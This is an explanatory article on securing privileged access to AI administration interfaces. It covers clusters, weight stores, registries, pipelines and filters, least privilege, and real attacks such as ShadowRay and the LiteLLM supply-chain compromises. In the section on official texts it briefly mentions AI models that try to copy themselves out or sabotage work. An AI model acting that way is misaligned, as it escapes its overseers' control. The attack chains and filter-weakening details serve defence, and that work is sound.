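# Privileged access to AI administration interfaces: minimisation, vaults, expiring credentials and isolation

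## AI administration interfaces and the vocabulary of access control

An AI administration interface lets a person or a program change how an organisation trains, stores, deploys or secures its AI systems. It can be a console, which is a set of web pages with buttons and forms; an application programming interface (API), which offers the same operations to other programs; or a command line, which takes typed instructions. People who only use an AI model send it questions and receive answers, and never see these interfaces. An administrator can stop the training run that produces the next model, copy the finished model, or change the filter that screens its answers.

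Security engineers often class AI administration interfaces as privileged, meaning that they let their users change, copy or disable things that ordinary users cannot. Much of the concern is about model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because a copy of the weights is in effect a copy of the model.

OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) outlines one real layout: machines in Microsoft's Azure cloud, Kubernetes software to distribute work among them, storage accounts for the weights, a central directory of staff identities, and pipelines that build and test the infrastructure. OpenAI later changed parts of this layout after a security incident in the summer of 2026 involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. It removed shared services that might be vulnerable and reduced standing privileges (permissions that remain in place even when unused),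 according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

### The interfaces around one model

The outermost interface is the account with the cloud company that rents out the machines used for training. A new Amazon Web Services (AWS) account starts with a single sign-in identity, the root user, which has complete access to every service and resource in the account. AWS advises against using it for everyday work and recommends creating a separate administrative user. From the console, an administrator can create or delete machines, storage and networks, and can issue access keys, which are strings of characters that programs use to log in. If the cluster and the weight store are both inside such an account, its administrators can usually reach either one through the underlying infrastructure, regardless of the access rules set in the cluster or the store.

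A training run occupies many machines, and a cluster scheduler decides which job runs on which machine. The scheduler belongs to the control plane, the part of a computing system that controls the rest. Kubernetes, an open-source system for managing clusters, grants permissions through roles, an approach called role-based access control (RBAC). Its strongest built-in role, cluster-admin, allows any action on any resource, according to Kubernetes' *Using RBAC Authorization*. The edit role does not let its holder view or change anyone's roles, but it does let them read the secrets in a namespace, which is a named partition of the cluster, and start programs there under any service account, which is an account that belongs to a program. Someone with the edit role can therefore gain the permissions of those service accounts. The read-only role, view, withholds secrets for that reason.

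*User Permissions*, by SchedMD, the developer of Slurm, describes three grades of special user in this scheduler, which is common on scientific supercomputers. A coordinator can add users to one account, change their limits and cancel or requeue their jobs. An operator can add, change or remove any user or account in the database and appoint other operators. An administrator can also change anything on the central controller as if they were root, the Unix user with unrestricted access.

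Ray, a framework that spreads Python programs across a cluster, has no such grades. According to Ray's *Security* page, the dashboard, job-submission service and remote client give complete access to the cluster and the machines under it, and nothing in Ray separates the developers who share a cluster. Until November 2025 the open-source version enforced no login on the dashboard. Saglam (2025), writing for Anyscale, the company that maintains Ray, acknowledged in *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray* that anyone who could reach the dashboard over the network could operate the cluster. Ray has since added authentication with a shared secret token, which is on by default for local clusters from version 2.59 and for all clusters from 2.61. This is an improvement on an open port, but the token does not expire, and every machine in the cluster and every person who connects to it holds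 the same one, so anyone who has it is in effect an administrator.

During training, the cluster reads data from storage and writes back checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at intervals. A storage administrator can read, copy, overwrite or delete these checkpoints and give other people access to them. In 2024, OpenAI required more than one person to approve access to the storage accounts with sensitive weights, and used private network links to reduce the accounts' exposure to the internet. RAND, an American research institute, lists controls on weights, including role-based access, isolated storage, and secure servers in place of local devices. It also recommends regular backups to guard against loss. Each backup, however, is another copy of the model with its own administrators.

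Researchers record the settings and results of each run in an experiment tracker and list the finished models, version by version, in a model registry. MLflow, an open-source program, provides both. The permissions in MLflow's *Role-Based Access Control (RBAC)* cover experiments, registered models and prompts, as well as the secrets and endpoints of MLflow's own gateway to AI models. Administrators have unrestricted access to all of these, and whoever runs the server can turn off logins by restarting it without one option, as MLflow's *Authentication with Username and Password* explains. Some deployment software loads whichever version the registry marks as current, which lets anyone with permission to edit the registry entry replace the model in production.

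A build pipeline tests each code change and then installs it. OpenAI describes its infrastructure in code files, so merging a change to a file changes the systems it describes. This means an engineer with no login on a cluster may still be able to alter it. Pipelines also need secrets to log in to the systems they change. OpenAI therefore restricts who may create, open or trigger its infrastructure pipelines, and requires several people to approve a merge into the deployment branch.

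Once a model is in service, an inference gateway receives requests, checks who sent them and forwards them to the model. (Inference is the running of a trained model.) As an example of what can be administered at this point, OpenAI's *Admin APIs* describes settings that let a customer's administrator list the models a project may or may not call, manage rate limits, and change how long OpenAI retains the project's data.

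Safety filters often run alongside the model and have their own settings. In Microsoft Foundry, a cloud service for running models, filters grade prompts and answers for violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm, and by default they block anything graded medium or high. According to Microsoft's *Configure content filters*, any customer can raise that threshold so that the filters block only content graded high. Any customer can also switch off the separate detector for jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards. Turning the harm filters off, partly or fully, requires Microsoft's approval. A header in a single request can also replace the deployment's filter configuration with another existing one, so the administrator who chose the deployment's filter does not control which filter applies to every call.

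The remaining settings govern the API keys that programs use to call the model. At OpenAI, only an organisation's owners can create an admin key. OpenAI's *Admin and Audit Logs API for the API Platform* states that, with the right permissions, such a key can add and delete users, change their roles, delete ordinary API keys and create further admin keys. Deleting a leaked admin key may therefore not shut out a thief, who could already have used it to create another. An audit log can record these changes, and once an owner has enabled it, nobody can disable it from the settings page.

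### One engineer's login

A hypothetical laboratory has 40 engineers, one training cluster that runs Kubernetes, and one store of model weights. All figures about it are invented. At the outset, all 40 engineers have full administrative permission on both the cluster and the store at all times. One morning, one of them is about to start a training job.

Her identity is the set of attributes that singles her out within the laboratory's systems, such as her user name, her email address and her membership of a group called "engineers". None of these is secret, so she has to authenticate to show that the account is hers. The *Glossary* of digital identity from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines this as proving possession and control of one or more authenticators that belong to the account. A password is an authenticator of the kind "something you know", and a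 hardware key is "something you have".

A counterfeit login page can collect a password as the user types it. A hardware key works by challenge and response. The login server sends a random number that it has never used before, the device signs the number with a private key that stays inside it, and the server checks the signature with the matching public key. An eavesdropper who records the exchange cannot reuse it, because the next login will use a different number. Current hardware keys also tie each signature to the address of the website that requested it, so the real site will reject a signature collected by a counterfeit page. NIST reserves the term "phishing resistance" for protection like this, which does not rely on the user's vigilance.

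Engineers tend to use "credential" for anything that proves an identity to a system, such as a password, key, certificate or token. NIST reserves the word for the record that ties an identity to an authenticator, and it lists "token" under "authenticator". People who run clusters usually use "token" to mean a string of characters that a server issues after a successful login.

That login opens a session, which lasts until she logs out or the server ends it. Her browser stores a session secret and sends it with each click, so she does not have to touch the hardware key again. With single sign-on, the same login works for many applications. But a thief who copies the session secret from her laptop may be able to use her session without the password or the hardware key.

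For the cluster, the login server issues a signed token that contains her identity, her groups, the service the token is for and its expiry time. When she types the command to start her training job, a program called kubectl attaches the token to the request and sends it over an encrypted connection to the cluster's API server. This is a bearer token, which means that anyone who holds it can use it. Kubernetes accepts two other proofs of identity, client certificates and an authenticating proxy.

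The API server begins authentication by verifying the token's signature. Then, in the order that the open-source login server Dex documents, it checks the expiry time, confirms the issuer and intended recipient, and reads the user's name and other attributes from the token. A request that fails authentication gets a 401 error. Kubernetes keeps no user list of its own, so the server depends entirely on the token's contents.

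The next step is authorisation, in which the server decides whether the user may do what she has asked. The request specifies a user, an action and an object. The server looks for a role, which is a named set of permissions, and for a binding that attaches the role to her or to one of her groups. Kubernetes roles can only add permissions, and the server returns error 403 if no binding allows the action. In the invented laboratory, the server finds a binding between "engineers" and cluster-admin, valid across the whole cluster, and allows the request. It would also have allowed a request to delete every job on the cluster. A narrower binding could have limited her to creating jobs in one namespace.

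The third check, admission control, examines the contents of the request. The server can reject a job that would have too much power over its machine; OpenAI used admission policies for this and to control network access. A single rejection stops the request. Admission controllers do not act on requests that only read, however, so a command that prints a stored secret passes through only the first two checks. Her job clears all three, the server writes it to its database, and the scheduler finds machines for it. If the laboratory has configured an audit log, it now has an entry with her user name.

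She may send hundreds of commands that day, and the server repeats these checks for each one without repeating the login. So if the laboratory removes her from "engineers" at noon, the morning's token still lists the group until it expires.

### Least privilege

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight design principles for protection mechanisms. One requires a check on every access to every object, and they advised scepticism towards any scheme that gains speed by remembering the result of an earlier check. Another, the principle of least privilege, is that every program and every user should operate "using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". A footnote on the original page, which Levchenko's *Principles* (2017) reproduces for a computer security course, traces this principle to a 1974 article.

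Their main reason was that least privilege limits the damage from an accident or error. It also reduces the number of ways privileged programs can interact, which makes unintended uses of privilege less likely, and it leaves fewer programs to audit when someone suspects misuse. These reasons hold even if no insider is malicious. They had in mind mistakes like a tired engineer with cluster-admin typing a deletion command in the wrong window as much as theft.

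A related principle in the same paper is to deny access by default. Saltzer and Schroeder argued that if a system grants permission explicitly, a mistake tends to cause a refusal, which somebody soon notices, but if it lists exclusions, a mistake lets people in and may go unnoticed. Kubernetes roles follow the first pattern because they can only add permissions.

The phrase "least set of privileges" covers three things that an organisation can vary separately: how many people and programs hold access, what the access covers, and how long it lasts. The AWS root user is a single identity, but its access covers everything and has no end date. A Slurm coordinator has power over only one account but keeps it until someone revokes it. OpenAI's AccessManager, the internal service through which its staff requested permissions in 2024, addressed both duration and scope. Grants for sensitive resources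 expired after a set period unless the holder renewed them. GPT-4 suggested specific roles to people who might otherwise have asked for a broad one, and human approvers were there to catch wrong suggestions.

In the invented laboratory, 40 engineers have access to two systems for all 8,760 hours of the year, which makes 40 × 2 × 8,760 = 700,800 hours of access. Halving each of the three numbers cuts the total to an eighth, or 87,600 hours. This measure is crude because it counts an hour of cluster-admin the same as an hour of permission to read one folder, and because an attacker needs only one working credential at the right moment. It also leaves out programs, although Saltzer and Schroeder's rule applies equally to programs and people. Every training job on the cluster runs under a service account with its own permissions.

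## Why AI administration interfaces count as privileged

Least privilege applies to every account, but an organisation's strictest access rules take too much time to apply everywhere. Requiring a second person's approval, for example, interrupts two people's work. The organisation therefore has to choose the systems and accounts those rules cover, known as its privileged scope. Product names are a poor guide to this choice, because one engineer may use the cluster console only to watch a graph while another uses it to delete a training run.

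### A test of five actions

A practical test looks at what an account can do through an interface. The account belongs in the privileged scope if it can do any one of these things:

- copy model weights;
- alter the training data or the rewards, which are the scores that determine which outputs training reinforces;
- change a safeguard, such as a content filter or the choice of model version in service;
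- create credentials or widen anyone's permissions;
- erase logs or switch them off.

Each of these actions is hard to undo or hard to notice. Nobody can recall a stolen copy of the weights. A change to data or rewards may only show up in the finished model's behaviour months later. A weakened filter affects every user until somebody checks it. New credentials can keep working after the account that created them is removed. Without logs, investigators may not be able to tell whether any of this happened.

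Security teams already define privileged roles by function. Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *AC-2(7) Privileged User Accounts* lists key management, account management, and the administration of databases, systems, networks and websites. It does not single out a researcher who can copy a model using ordinary file permissions on a folder of checkpoints. An AI developer's list therefore also needs items on weights, training and safeguards.

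The test often gives different answers for different roles on the same product:

| Interface | Role in scope | What decides it | Role out of scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud account | Administrator | Can usually do all five | Reader of bills |
| Kubernetes cluster | cluster-admin, edit | Can read secrets and run programs under other accounts | view |
| Slurm scheduler | Administrator, operator | Can add users and appoint operators | User who submits jobs |
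| Ray cluster | Anyone who can connect | Can run any code on the machines | None |
| Weight store | Anyone who can read checkpoints | Can copy weights | Auditor who sees only file names and sizes |
| Tracker and registry | Editor of the production entry | Can replace the model in service | Reader of results |
| Build pipeline | Anyone who can change or trigger it alone | Can act with the pipeline's credentials | Reader of code that contains no secrets |
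| Inference gateway | Administrator | Can change permitted models and data retention | Program that sends requests |
| Safety filter | Administrator of the deployment | Can raise thresholds | Reader of the settings |
| API key settings | Owner, holder of an admin key | Can create further admin keys | Holder of an ordinary key |

Some roles are borderline. A Slurm coordinator can add users to one account, but this only lets them run jobs under that account. A laboratory could reasonably treat coordinators as unprivileged unless the account is used to train a model meant for release. In Microsoft Foundry, a request header can select another filter configuration, so a program that only sends requests can weaken a safeguard if any of the existing configurations is weak.

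A read-only dashboard that plots training progress and machine use meets none of the five criteria, so engineers can open it under ordinary rules, provided it displays no secrets and the software actually prevents changes. In October 2026, the security company Check Point described a flaw in LiteLLM, a gateway that stores a company's keys to outside AI models and forwards requests to them. ITPro's *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft* reports that any user, even one with read-only access, could reach administrative functions and take over the gateway. LiteLLM has fixed the flaw. Check Point's advice, reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Warning Over High-Risk Security Vulnerabilities*, included confirming that users with limited roles are limited in practice. An organisation that treats a role as unprivileged should therefore try the forbidden actions from a test account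 with that role.

### Indirect privilege

An account that fails the test may still be able to reach a privileged action in several steps. A directed graph, a set of points joined by arrows, can represent these routes. Each person, credential, program and system is a point, and an arrow runs from A to B if whoever controls A can use its normal functions to gain control of B.

Let P be the set of points that can perform at least one of the five actions directly. An account outside P has indirect privilege if a chain of arrows leads from it into P. We can find all such accounts by starting with P, adding every point that has an arrow into the set, and repeating until there is nothing left to add. The resulting set, R(P), contains everyone and everything that can reach a privileged action. A list of administrators usually covers only the people in P.

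Suppose the invented laboratory has cut its human cluster administrators from 40 to 4. A researcher outside that group has no role on the cluster, and the API server answers her commands with error 403. She can, however, edit the file that lists the steps of a build pipeline. The pipeline logs in to the cluster under a service account that has cluster-admin. Her route to the weights is short:

1. She adds a step to the file, such as a command that prints the cluster's stored secrets.
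2. The pipeline runs the file as written.
3. The API server authenticates the service account, finds its cluster-admin binding and allows the command.
4. The output includes a credential for the weight store, which she can use to copy the weights.

Every check on the cluster has worked as designed. The cluster's audit log contains the service account's name, not the engineer's, so investigators would have to match that entry with the pipeline's own records. If 30 of the 40 engineers can edit the file, including the 4 administrators, then 30 people have the power of a cluster administrator.

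The laboratory can break this chain in more than one place. It can give the service account a narrower role, such as permission to update one application in one namespace, which removes the arrow to cluster-admin. It can also require a second engineer to approve each change to the file. An attacker would then need to control both engineers' accounts, which is shown in the graph as a single arrow starting from two points.

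In 2026, attackers reached LiteLLM's users through a longer chain of this kind. According to The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM*, which draws on the project's own analysis, the chain began on 27 May, when someone published a configuration file in a public code repository. The file contained the master key to an experimental platform for AI agents. The team flagged the key for revocation, but nobody revoked it.

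On 10 October an attacker used the key to enter the platform and found a GitHub token that belonged to the organisation's owner and gave access to all of LiteLLM's repositories. The attacker ran build workflows with that access and obtained the tokens of two more engineers. The attacker then used one token to trigger a malicious release on 21 October and another to approve it. The release collected credentials from the machines that installed it, and had about 49,000 downloads before the package index quarantined it.

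Most lists of privileged credentials would omit a key to an experimental platform, but in this case such a key gave the attacker a path to the machines of LiteLLM's users. The two-person rule did not stop the release because the attacker controlled both accounts. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reported that the attacker used yet another engineer's account to delete the workflow records, which left investigators with fewer logs.

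### Microsoft's planes and tiers

Microsoft applies similar reasoning in its advice to corporate customers. Its older model for Windows networks had three tiers, with the systems that control identities in the top tier, Tier 0. Microsoft's *Design an enterprise access architecture* replaces the tiers with planes and access pathways. The control plane enforces access decisions and usually centres on the identity systems. The management plane is where staff deploy, configure and operate systems. The data and workload plane contains the applications, data and models that the business values.

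"Control plane" has a narrower meaning here than it has for engineers who run clusters, because Microsoft's definitions would place most functions of the Kubernetes API server and scheduler in the management plane. A laboratory's staff directory and login server fall in the control plane under these definitions, its cloud console and build pipeline in the management plane, and its weights and training data in the data and workload plane.

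Only the control plane inherits Tier 0 rank. The management plane and the administration of individual workloads both come from the old Tier 1. A cluster scheduler is still a privileged tool despite its lower rank. Microsoft describes both the control and management planes as having inherent control over business-critical assets, and warns that an attacker who compromises either one can often take over the workloads indirectly. Microsoft's security benchmark for cloud customers therefore advises them to limit the number of privileged accounts in all three planes.

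An earlier version, Microsoft's *Enterprise access model*, says that organisations should prevent anyone in a lower plane from controlling a higher one, whether through attacks or "abuse of legitimate processes". The researcher who edits the pipeline file is an example of such abuse, because she exploits no flaw and uses only permissions that the laboratory gave her.

### What official texts require

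The EU has written specific rules for interfaces to weights. They are in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025. The chapter is for providers of the most advanced models on the EU market, a group that its chairs expected to number about 5 to 15. Appendix 4.3 deals with interface access to unreleased model parameters (another name for weights) while they are in use. Companies that sign the Code commit to four things:

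- They explicitly authorise only the people and software that need access, enforce this with multi-factor authentication (a login that requires at least two kinds of proof), and check the authorisations at least every six months.
- A security team reviews the software interfaces that have access to the parameters, or automated reviews examine the interfaces' code to the highest standard that the company uses for other sensitive code.
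- They harden those interfaces to reduce the risk of theft, for example by limiting the rate of output.
- They limit the number of people who have access through interfaces without such hardening.

A limit on output can slow the theft of a model's weights. In a hypothetical case where the weights occupy 1 terabyte and an interface releases at most 100 kilobytes a second, a full copy would take about 116 days. An attacker with ten accounts, each with its own limit, would need only about 12 days, so the limit should apply to the total flow out of the system as well as to each account.

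Appendix 4.4 covers insider threats, both from people and from models that try to copy themselves out or sabotage work. Signatories commit to run background checks on employees and contractors, train staff to recognise and report insider threats, place models in sandboxes (isolated environments), and check training data for signs of tampering. The background checks cover anyone who has, or "might reasonably obtain", read or write access to unreleased parameters or to the systems that manage access to them. This wording can include people with indirect privilege, such as the researcher with the pipeline file.

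The two appendices cover part of the five-action test. They deal in detail with copying weights and also address tampering with training data and access to the systems that grant permissions. Neither has a specific measure on who may change a deployed model's content filters or delete logs.

The EU AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) is one voluntary way for providers covered by the EU's AI Act to meet their binding obligations under it. According to the Code, adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The security commitment exempts any model that is less capable than at least one model whose parameters anyone can download. For other models, it applies until the provider publishes the parameters or securely deletes them.

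The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) covers many more organisations, including companies that only deploy AI systems, but it is less specific. Developers and operators "shall" evaluate their access control frameworks and identify measures to secure APIs, models, data and pipelines. Developers shall also create dedicated environments for development and model tuning, with technical controls to ensure separation and least privilege. If model weights could be confidential, they shall apply "proportionate protections". These provisions do not specify how often access must be reviewed or how users must log in. The Code also recommends an audit log of changes to system prompts (standing instructions to a model) and other model configuration. This recommendation addresses safeguards more directly than the EU's Appendix 4.3 does.

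This Code is voluntary too, and "shall" marks a requirement only for organisations that choose to follow it. The UK government wrote it as the basis for a global standard at ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute. It planned to submit the Code and an implementation guide there, then update both to match the resulting standard.

In the United States, the main reference is NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), usually cited as SP 800-53. Its control AC-6, as worded in STIG Viewer's online copy, *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*, requires an organisation to allow only the access that users, "or processes acting on behalf of users", need for their assigned tasks. It therefore applies to a build pipeline's service account as much as to a researcher.

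Several parts of AC-6 have blanks for the organisation to fill in. AC-6(7) requires a periodic review of privileges and the removal of those that nobody can justify, but STIG Viewer's copy shows that it leaves the interval blank. AC-6(2) requires people with access to security functions to use a non-privileged account for their other work. FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services, fills the blank in that rule with "all security functions". Federal agencies must apply the catalogue to their own systems, while a private AI laboratory adopts it by choice or because a customer requires it.

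None of this text is specific to AI. NIST is developing overlays, which adapt the catalogue's controls to particular kinds of system, and lists model weights and configuration settings among the components they will address. The project began as Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems. It became *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* in October 2026, after an executive order directed federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

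The overlay most relevant to administration interfaces would be "Security Controls for AI Developers". NIST's project page, updated on 20 October 2026, lists it as one of five proposed use cases but has no draft of it. The only overlay text on the page is an annotated outline from January 2026 on using and fine-tuning predictive AI. An American developer that wants to apply AC-6 to its training cluster therefore has to work out the details itself.

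### Ray dashboards and AI gateways on the open internet

Many teams install these interfaces as developer tools and assume that only colleagues can reach them. The best-documented result is a series of attacks on Ray clusters. The first campaign ran from September 2023 to March 2024, according to *ShadowRay*, an entry in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods.

Oligo Security, the company that discovered the campaign, found hundreds of compromised clusters, including some at medical companies and universities. Anyone who reached a dashboard could steal models, infect them during training or interfere with their answers. Some clusters also exposed passwords for production databases, access to cloud accounts, or a Ray component with administrator permissions in Kubernetes. Oligo valued the machines and computing power that might have been compromised at almost a billion dollars.

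*ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025), published by the same company, describes a second campaign. By then, more than 230,000 Ray servers were open to the internet, compared with a few thousand at the time of the first. That figure counts exposed servers rather than victims, and it includes some honeypots, which are decoys researchers set up to attract attackers. One compromised cluster had more than a thousand active machines and would have cost over $3 million a year to rent. A server elsewhere had access to 240 gigabytes of compressed source code, models and datasets. The attackers used Ray's own scheduling functions to run their software on every machine in a cluster.

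The attackers made their money mainly by mining cryptocurrency on the hijacked machines. Lumelsky and Elbaz also found that the attackers had taken database credentials, but reported only that they could steal the proprietary models, not that they were known to have done so. The campaigns are therefore strong evidence that outsiders gained the ability to copy weights, but weaker evidence that they used it. Oligo sells software that detects such attacks, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

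Anyscale, which maintains Ray, disputed that the missing login was a vulnerability, arguing that Ray was meant to run only inside a strictly controlled network. In December 2025, the bodies that catalogue software flaws rejected an entry about Ray's login being off by default, partly because the vendor's security model did not treat this as a flaw (NVD's *CVE-2025-34351*, 2025). Oligo Security had already warned that many scanners ignore disputed entries. A laboratory that relies on a scanner to identify its dangerous interfaces could therefore miss Ray's, which the five-action test would catch.

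The controlled network also has weaknesses. In August 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added a different Ray flaw to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities and gave federal civilian agencies three days to fix it. If a developer running an old version of Ray on a laptop visited a malicious web page, the page's author could run commands on that laptop. Saglam (2026), in *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing*, pointed out that every host and service inside the network boundary is, in effect, authorised to submit work to the cluster. Token login was still optional in Ray then, although Anyscale was working to make it the default.

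AI gateways have a different weakness, since one program holds the keys to many services. In August, Microsoft (2026) published its investigation of three intrusions. In the first, attackers took over a LiteLLM gateway, collected its keys for outside AI models, read its database and installed a way to return later. In the second, attackers altered RAGFlow, a program that lets models answer questions from a company's documents, so that it sent the attackers every key an administrator entered from then on. The third target was Kestra, which runs automated workflows. Anyone who can create a workflow in Kestra can run code on the machine that executes it, and from that machine the attackers could read other programs' credentials.

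The attackers also used the LiteLLM and Kestra machines to mine cryptocurrency. Microsoft gave no number of victims, and three cases cannot show how common such intrusions are. It advised treating AI gateways as "Tier-0 secrets stores", requiring a login on every interface, and keeping management interfaces off the public internet. Microsoft put these request-forwarding gateways in the same tier as a company's central directory because of the keys they hold.

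In March 2026, an earlier attack on LiteLLM's software supply chain produced a 153-gigabyte archive of stolen data, which the security company Hudson Rock linked to 2,488 corporate domains, according to Help Net Security. Within about four and a half hours of the October release, the attacker was testing stolen AWS credentials to see which AI models they gave access to, The Vanguard USA reported.

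### How wide the scope should be

A very wide scope has drawbacks, even though these cases seem to favour it. If every research tool is privileged, engineers will meet the same barriers when they read a graph as when they copy a model, and approvers will soon stop looking closely. Suppose each of the invented laboratory's 40 engineers performs 20 actions a day that need approval, and each approval takes two minutes. Approvers would then have 800 requests to review every day, which would take almost 27 hours. The laboratory would have to hire several full-time approvers or, more probably, accept that requests would be approved without thought.

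People also look for ways around such rules. Microsoft's *Establish an Access and Identities discipline* warns that overly restrictive controls frustrate users and drive them to shadow IT, meaning tools the organisation does not know about or manage. If a researcher moves an experiment to a personal cloud account, the rules no longer cover it. Microsoft gives no figures for this effect, and neither the EU Code nor the UK Code estimates how much its access rules would slow research, so the objection is based more on experience than on measurement.

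The usual reply is that the strict rules should cover particular actions rather than whole products. Microsoft takes this approach in its planning guidance, which applies security levels to access paths as well as identities. In a model registry, reading results would need no special permission, while changing the production entry would fall under the strict rules. If only 2% of the laboratory's 800 daily actions meet one of the five criteria, 16 need approval, which takes 32 minutes a day. Each request concerns an action that could do serious harm, so an approver has reason to read it.

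This is the better rule, but it depends on software that can distinguish between the actions. Ray has no role with fewer privileges, so a laboratory must either treat the whole product as privileged or put another program in front of it that controls who may do what. Lumelsky and Elbaz recommended this kind of proxy for any Ray dashboard that must be reachable over a network.

The criterion on training data and rewards is the hardest to apply, because researchers change these every day and a literal reading would bring most of the research staff into scope. A laboratory can narrow it to the training of models that will go into service or whose weights it needs to protect. Researchers could then change anything in small experiments, provided that no chain of access led from the experimental machines to the production model. The dedicated environments in the UK Code would support this only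 if they also had separate credentials, because a shared pipeline account with access to both sides would reconnect them.

Even a correct scope can go out of date quickly. Until October 2026, a LiteLLM release needed approval from an account tied to a particular device. In the same week as the malicious release, the team relaxed that rule to let any two engineers trigger and approve a release. This gave the engineers' tokens a new power, and a review every six months, the minimum in the EU Code, would probably have come too late to reveal the change.

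## Cutting down who holds access, and to what

Once an organisation knows which accounts are privileged, it can begin minimisation, which means reducing both the number of people and programs with access and what each of them can do. In the invented laboratory, cutting the cluster's administrators from 40 to 4 leaves 36 fewer administrator accounts for a thief to steal. The laboratory first has to work out which 4 people need the role and what access the other 36 should have instead.

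### A cycle of listing, comparing and removing

1. List every account and role, including service accounts, and name an owner for each.
2. Work out each account's effective permissions, meaning everything that its roles and group memberships allow between them.
3. Compare these with the logs for a set period, such as 90 days, to see which permissions the account used.
4. Remove the surplus, or replace a broad role with a narrower one.
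5. Watch for jobs and tools that stop working, and restore what they need.
6. Repeat, because new projects bring new permissions.

The first step can turn up forgotten accounts. IT Brew's *Boo! Beware the ghost admin!* quotes Craig Birch of Cayosoft, an identity-software company, who uses "ghost admin" for a non-human account that has administrative power but no oversight. Some ghost admins date from test environments or migrations between systems. The article also describes a case from the security company Proofpoint in which attackers took over seven unmanaged service accounts at organisations in Chile. The accounts had no history of legitimate logins, which suggested default or easily guessed passwords that nobody had changed. Birch recommends giving every service account an owner who regularly confirms that the organisation still needs it, and assigning a new owner when that person leaves.

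Effective permissions include indirect ones, such as a pipeline file that lets a researcher act as an administrator. Comparing permissions with their use depends on what the logs cover. If the weight store does not log reads, permission to read checkpoints will look unused even when researchers rely on it every day.

For the fifth step, Erich Kron of the security company KnowBe4 told IT Brew that he would disable a suspect account, or give it a very strong password, and wait a few months before deleting it. The wait gives any monthly or quarterly jobs that still use the account time to fail while the change is easy to reverse. On a Kubernetes cluster, a sudden run of 403 errors (refused requests) from one service account shows what the change has broken.

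### The permission gap

The permission gap measures how much of a role is surplus:

gap = (permissions granted − permissions used) ÷ permissions granted

Each permission here allows one action on one kind of object, such as deleting jobs or reading checkpoints. Suppose the 36 engineers who are no longer administrators now hold a role called "trainer", which grants 50 permissions. According to the logs, the group used 8 of these permissions over 90 days. The gap between permissions granted and used is (50 − 8) ÷ 50, or 84%. The laboratory removes 36 of the unused permissions and keeps the other 6, which the role's owner can justify. The role now grants 14 permissions, and its gap is (14 − 8) ÷ 14, or 43%.

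The figure for the whole role does not show how its holders differ. Before the cut, the 36 engineers held 36 × 50 = 1,800 individual grants. If they used an average of 3 permissions each, they used 108 of those grants, a gap of 94%. A difference of this kind suggests splitting the role, perhaps into one for submitting jobs and another for managing storage.

A role with a low gap can still be dangerous, because the formula counts every permission equally. Suppose 41 of the 42 unused permissions only let engineers read things like job names, and the last one lets them copy finished weights. Removing the 41 would cut the gap from 84% to 11% but leave the dangerous permission in place. The laboratory should therefore start by removing the unused permissions that meet one of the five criteria for privileged scope, even if this barely lowers the gap.

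The formula also does not work for cluster-admin, because the number of permissions that role grants increases whenever someone installs software that adds a new kind of object to the cluster. A laboratory has to replace such a role with an explicit list of permissions before it can apply the formula.

### Rare but necessary permissions

Removing every permission that the logs do not show in use would also remove some that the laboratory needs. Suppose an engineer has to restore a checkpoint from backup once a year on average, at unpredictable times. The chance that she does no restores in a given 90-day period is e^(−90/365), or about 78%, so a rule based on 90 days of logs would usually remove her permission. With a year of logs, the chance is still 37%. Reducing it to 5% would take about three years of logs, and few roles stay the same for that long.

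Many rarely used permissions are for emergencies, such as restoring a damaged store or revoking a stolen key, so people would discover that one was missing only when they needed it. One remedy is to hold a restoration drill during the logging period, so that the permissions it uses appear in the logs. Another is to move rarely used permissions out of the everyday role into one that people request when necessary.

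Logged use of a role does not prove that its holder needs it, either. An engineer who uses cluster-admin only to read job logs could do the same with the view role. Activity by someone with stolen credentials also appears in the logs as use. The owner of a role should therefore make the final decision, using the logs as evidence.

### Surplus privilege in real organisations

Good measurements of the permission gap in real organisations are scarce. Most of the recent figures cover related problems, such as administrator accounts with weak logins and the time it takes to correct excessive permissions.

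Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) draws on data from almost a hundred contributors and covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches between November 2024 and October 2025. According to IT Brew, the report found that 37% of organisations had an administrator account with multi-factor authentication disabled on a cloud infrastructure service, though the article does not say how many organisations were sampled. One such account was enough for an organisation to be counted, so the share of administrator accounts without this protection could be much smaller, but an attacker needs only one of them.

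Verizon also examined how quickly companies' outside suppliers corrected faults in their cloud accounts. Only 23% of these suppliers fully fixed missing or badly secured multi-factor authentication, although half of the 7,513 faults were gone within a month. Fixing half of the weak passwords and wrongly set permissions took almost eight months. At that pace, more than half of the faults found in one review would still be there at the next if reviews took place every six months, the minimum frequency in the EU's Code. The eight-month figure combines passwords and permissions, so the time for permissions alone could be longer or shorter.

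The same report found that attackers got in by exploiting software vulnerabilities in 31% of breaches and by abusing credentials in 13%. An intruder who takes over a program through a flaw usually starts with that program's permissions, which is a reason to reduce the permissions of programs as well as people.

### Finding excess privilege with a hypergraph

Working out effective permissions becomes slow when thousands of accounts have overlapping roles. Sitharaman, Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Privilege Analysis for Multi-Cloud Big Data Platforms*, propose using a hypergraph. Its lines, called hyperedges, can each join more than two points, so one can connect a role, a type of storage and the policy that governs them. Each hyperedge has a label listing the permitted actions.

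The software checks whether a user can read a database by looking for a chain of hyperedges from the user to the database in which every label includes "read". It compares sets of users, roles and resources, which takes fewer steps than following each connection separately. Temporary access is easy to withdraw because deleting one hyperedge removes it from everyone that hyperedge covers.

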